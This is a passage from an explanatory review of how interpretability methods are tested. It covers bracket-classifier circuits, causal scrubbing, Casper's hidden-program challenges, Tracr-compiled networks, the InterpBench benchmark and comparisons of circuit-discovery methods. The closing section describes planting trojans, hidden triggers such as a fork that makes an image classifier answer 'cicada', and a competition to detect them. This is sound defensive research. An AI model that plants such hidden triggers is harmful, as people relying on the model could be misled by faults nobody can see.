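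Uniform attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average, but it had large effects on the wrongly ordered ones. Its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Redwood ran its causal scrubbing experiments only on random strings, so a replacement that didn't reduce performance there could still reduce it on more difficult strings.

Networks that follow the same rule can also differ internally. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* describes two-layer transformers trained to predict the next bracket in strings with two types of bracket. All of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. Across 40 random starting points, the average sum of squared differences between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 between purely random patterns.

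The paper explains this variety mathematically. A matched pair of brackets does not affect which bracket may come next, so the contributions of its two halves must cancel out in the second layer. For a simplified class of networks, the paper proves that perfect prediction requires essentially only this condition, which a great many attention patterns satisfy. It also proves that two networks that compute different functions can share a weight matrix, so nobody could tell them apart from that matrix alone.

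Head 0.0's nearly opposite vectors cancel in a similar way, which its attention pattern alone would not reveal. The rule requires some such calculation, but another network could divide it among its components quite differently.

The list-closing circuit in OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also relies on averaging. The researchers trained the model on Python code with most of its weights fixed at zero. One head averages a signal for opening brackets only, and a head two layers later applies a threshold to the average to tell nested lists from flat ones. If the text has k opening brackets among N tokens, the average is proportional to k/N. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens therefore gives the same value as a nested list with two in 40, so no fixed threshold can separate flat from nested lists at every length. The researchers predicted that the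 model would close very long nested lists with too few brackets, and it made this error even with all its components in place.

Head 0.0's signal is zero at any length when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, so adding balanced brackets does not move the boundary between pass and fail. OpenAI's circuit has no such fixed boundary because its signal responds only to opening brackets. The signal for a nested list can therefore fall below the threshold because of length alone.

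OpenAI's researchers tested their circuits by fixing every component outside the circuit at its average value, and they accept that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. But they also predicted specific mistakes and produced them in the complete model, which is the kind of evidence Shlegeris came to prefer. Chan and colleagues thought a more precise, position-by-position account of head 0.0's attention could help predict strings that fool the bracket classifier, but they left this for future work.

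## Models with hidden or built-in answers

Anyone who studies the bracket classifier knows which rule it has to follow, and so knows what to look for inside it. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, thought that advantages like this made mechanistic interpretability look more successful than it was. Researchers picked small tasks with simple solutions, guessed the mechanism from the solution and then found it in the network. Casper objected that engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve with a short program, so they have no simple solution to guess from.

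In February 2023 Casper published two trained networks and kept secret the programs that had labelled their training data. To win, a solver had to recover the program and give a well-supported account of how the network worked. Casper wanted to set problems that solvers could not cherry-pick, as explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge outright and the second with a reservation, and Casper and Nanda gave $1,500 to charity as the prize. Each solution took the pair about 24 working hours, plus a couple of days for Heimersheim to run further tests and write it up. Casper had expected the challenges to last longer, and several other people who tried them got stuck.

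### The image challenge

The first network is a small convolutional network, which scans images with learned filters. It sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into class 0 and class 1, and gets 95.6% of test images right. As hints, Casper revealed that the labelling rule would fit in one sentence and published a picture of a handwritten "1".

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started with the 200 neurons just before the output. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each image's 200 activations as a point in two dimensions. The points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They then used feature visualisation, which generates images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, to find out what the arms represented. For most of the neurons that mattered, the result was either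 a "1" or something like its photographic negative. The hint image landed at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay along the other.

This suggested a rule based on the dot product Σ x·(c − ½), where x is an image and c is the hint image, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The dot product is high for images that resemble the "1" and low for images that resemble its negative. The solvers assigned middle values to class 0 and both extremes to class 1. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Since the network misclassifies over 4% of test images, they did not expect any simple rule to do much better.

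Casper's program used the L1 distance, Σ|x − c|, which adds up the differences between the two images pixel by pixel. It put images at a medium distance in class 0 and all others in class 1. This looks like a different rule, but it is almost the same one. If a pixel of c is black, its contribution to the distance is x, and if it is white, the contribution is 1 − x. The expression c − 2x(c − ½) gives both of these values, so for a black-and-white template

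Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2 Σ x·(c − ½).

The first term is the same for every image, so ranking images by distance gives the reverse order of ranking them by dot product, and a middle band in one ranking is also a middle band in the other. The real template has some grey pixels, but the equation still holds wherever x is pure black or white. Only pixels that are grey in both images can make the two rules disagree.

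The solvers then tested their account of the mechanism. They identified 48 neurons that detect the "1", 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. All the active neurons push towards class 1, so the model outputs class 0 when neither group responds. Setting the neurons to zero gave misleading results because the detectors for the negative are not at zero when inactive, and the change pushed almost every image into class 1. The solvers instead switched off each group by setting its neurons to their lowest values in the dataset. This reduced accuracy to chance on the images that group was supposed to detect and barely affected accuracy on the images assigned to the other group.

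Causal scrubbing left 93–94% of the network's labels unchanged. Under the solvers' rule, about 31,000 of the 60,000 images belong to class 1, so always answering class 1 would match only about 52% of the labels. This baseline makes the result easier to interpret than Redwood's scores for the bracket classifier.

Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but regretted publishing the hint. One person used it to find the labelling function by playing with the model, without mechanistic analysis. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. But they used the hint image at a decisive step, so the challenge is better evidence that they could explain the mechanism than that they could have found the rule without help.

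### The number-pair challenge

The second network is a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it gets about 97% of the other half right.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that attention did little. When they fixed every head's attention weights at their averages, the network still gave its usual answer for 92.9% of pairs. In this simplified network, the residual stream after attention is a constant plus one vector that depends on x and another that depends on y. Two directions in it largely settle the answer. Along each direction the network computes a "filter",

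f(x) + g(y),

where f and g are just lists of learned numbers, with one entry for each possible input. The network outputs 1 if both filters exceed their thresholds, and the MLP carries out this AND. The four lists reproduce 91.5% of the full network's answers. In a causal scrubbing test of the step from the filters to the answer, about 94% of answers survived. That test did not cover how the network computes the filters from x and y.

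Casper's program, which resembles none of this, adds up a score and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more. Two of its tests compare powers of x and y, and another term depends on the remainder when the whole-number part of x^1.5 is divided by 8. That remainder changes irregularly as x increases, so neighbouring values of x can produce quite different labels. For x = 16, the label is 1 when y is between 2 and 48 and 0 otherwise, while for x = 17 it is 1 when y is above 2 and 0 otherwise.

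The solvers did not recover this program, and argued that nobody could find it in the weights because the network had never learned it. They thought the network had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and inferred the rest from nearby pairs. This is plausible because, for any x, the label changes at most twice as y goes from 0 to 112, and the training data included about half of the values of y, so the network only has to learn roughly where the changes occur.

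### What the missing program means

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not regard this as a failure. They wanted to explain the network, and they doubted that knowing Casper's program would help anyone predict what the network would do. Casper accepted the solution, "just with an asterisk", and agreed that it was not a loss for interpretability in general. But Casper thought the result counted against the common hope that training leads networks to discover the compact program behind their data. If networks mostly interpolate instead, researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms inside them, or to get much from microscope AI, the idea of learning about the world by studying a model's internals.

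One network is weak evidence for so general a claim, and training put little pressure on this network to learn the program, because copying the answer from a neighbouring pair usually works in Casper's task. In modular addition, copying always fails because the remainder changes whenever either number changes by one, and Nanda's network did learn a compact algorithm for that task. The two cases suggest that what a network learns depends on whether interpolation is good enough, which nobody knows in advance for most real tasks.

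According to a later analysis, the second network does use an algorithm. The proposed algorithm classifies each value of x by its pattern of labels, such as "0 then 1" or "0 then 1 then 0", and then approximates the values of y at which the label changes. In this account, groups of MLP neurons push the output toward one label over part of the range of y. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match 98.7% of the network's answers.

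The analysis also found more structure in the attention heads. Fixing the attention of every head except head 2 preserved 97.1% of the answers, compared with 92.9% when all the heads were fixed. From the residual stream after attention, a simple linear classifier could recover x every time but y only 78% of the time. This could explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries between labels, a question Casper felt the first solution had left open. If the network has precise information about x but only approximate information about y, it will get the pattern right but misplace the points where the label changes.

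The two accounts may be partly compatible, since one describes the input to the MLP and the other describes its neurons. The researcher who proposed the second account was not certain it was right, and checked it by hand-setting the weights of a new transformer so that a similar mechanism reproduced the labelling function perfectly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that Casper's network uses it. Casper's program can't show which account is right either, because it doesn't describe the network's internals. The first account passed causal scrubbing, so if it is wrong, the test missed the error.

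*Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes a way to grade explanations of a model without already knowing the correct one. An explanation should make it possible to estimate the model's loss without running the model on sample inputs, and the estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation. This is hard even for tiny networks like those the Alignment Research Center has published, which perform tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

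Casper instead concluded that future challenges should move away from toy problems. One commenter objected that toy problems are open to more people, take fewer resources and isolate one difficulty at a time. They also let immature methods develop before anyone invests heavily in them, and researchers can later discard whatever fails to scale. Casper replied that toy problems, selective choice of tasks and a lack of scalability had helped make the field relatively unproductive. The commenter's argument is strong for teaching and early development, but it depends on researchers moving on to larger models and discarding what fails there.

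### Compiling a program into a network

Researchers can know a network's mechanism in advance by writing the mechanism first and building the network from it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on one position at a time become MLPs, and operations that select and average values from other positions become attention heads. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation separately, arranges the translated operations in layers and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

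One of Tracr's example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". In the compiled network, an MLP writes 1 wherever there is an "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these values. The bracket classifier's head 0.0 does nearly the same thing with opening brackets, but attends forwards instead of backwards. Tracr's examples also include a program that checks whether brackets are balanced, so an instructor could give students a bracket model whose circuit is known for certain.

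A compiled network would be an unusually easy test case. Most of its weights are zero and each variable has its own labelled place, whereas trained networks often pack many features into shared dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For the letter-counting program, this cut 14 dimensions to 6 with no real loss of performance. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, where the compiled version had used a separate dimension for each possible position. Because compression had changed the mechanism, the program no longer reliably described how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues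 recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, since a method that passes them may still fail on a trained network.

### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, get more natural weights by training a network to use a chosen circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow circuits compiled by Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had proposed for how GPT-2-small picks the right name to complete a sentence. Each part of the circuit is assigned to a component of the new network, and some components are left out of the circuit on purpose. Training then combines three goals:

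1. Replace the output of a component in the circuit with its output on another input, and make the same replacement in the original program. The network should give the same answer as the program.
2. Replace the output of a component outside the circuit in the same way. The answer should stay correct for the original input.
3. Run the network without any replacement. The answer should be correct.

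An earlier method lacked the second goal, and components outside the circuit ended up affecting the answer. Gupta and colleagues included that goal and trained their 16 main networks until each one met the first two goals on every validation example. The networks' weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, unlike the weights Tracr produces.

Causal scrubbing makes the same kind of replacements. An InterpBench network should therefore pass causal scrubbing on its own circuit almost by construction, so we learn little about the test from a pass. The networks are more useful for checking whether causal scrubbing rejects wrong circuits. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, some outside the circuit affected the answer. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, as Heimersheim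 and Hobbhahn found in their own work.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's true connections above the others. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter to the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found little difference between these two methods. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, did badly. A version that averages the gradients over several intermediate points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

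Part of this ranking may come from how the networks were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks met the goals perfectly, and such small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them. The methods might rank differently on an ordinary network.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the averaged-gradient version the default in their software, which works on models with billions of parameters. ACDC takes far more computation because it runs the model separately for every connection it considers. Seth and colleagues also warn that, when researchers score a circuit by disabling everything outside it, the way they disable those parts can reverse the ranking of methods. InterpBench largely avoids this problem because it compares the connections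 a method finds with a known list. But each of its networks carries out a single small algorithm. Gupta and colleagues did not use them to evaluate sparse autoencoders, for example, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

### Planting faults in an image classifier

Casper's next step was to test whether interpretability tools help people find faults in a larger network. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper agreed that helping people find faults was roughly what interpretability was for, but accepted that others valued it more for basic discoveries. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a standard image classifier with 1,000 categories. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. Four of the triggers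 were small patches pasted into the image, four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur, applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects. For example, after training on some deliberately mislabelled pictures, the network tended to classify pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

The researchers know the triggers, so they can grade the answers, but they know nothing about the circuit that links a fork to a cicada. The test therefore measures whether a tool helps someone find a fault, but not whether anyone understands the mechanism.

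Casper and colleagues first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influence the network's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger, most did little or no better than a simple edge detector. They then tested nine methods that generate images from the network itself, so the user doesn't need an example of the trigger. Each of 1,000 participants saw the images from one method, or from all nine together, and chose each trigger from eight options. With the best single method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. If they guessed at random whenever the images didn't help, they recognised the trigger in only about 42% of cases. No method worked for the style trojans.

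A public competition followed, from September 2023 to March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 for the best method that beat the 49% record, and one of the four featured entries, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, set a new record. Entrants could also try to identify the secret triggers of four more trojans, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two of the five entries identified all four triggers, and that 15 of the 20 guesses across all five were right. The potted plant made the network answer "punching bag", but one entrant guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves, which the network could easily associate with punching bags without any trojan.

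Both entries that found every secret trigger got round this problem by comparing the faulty network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's entry, for example, looked for concepts that influenced the faulty network's answer but not the clean network's. This strategy is legitimate when someone may have tampered with a public model and the original is still available. It would not help with a fault that arose in ordinary training, because there would be no clean copy to compare.

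The style trojans remained hard to find in the competition, even though they were among the most reliable faults in the network. They worked 82% to 100% of the time, while the ordinary objects that several methods could reveal worked only 31% to 43% of the time. The strength of a trigger's effect is evidently a poor guide to how easily people can find it. Casper and colleagues suspect that real faults are even harder to find, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer.
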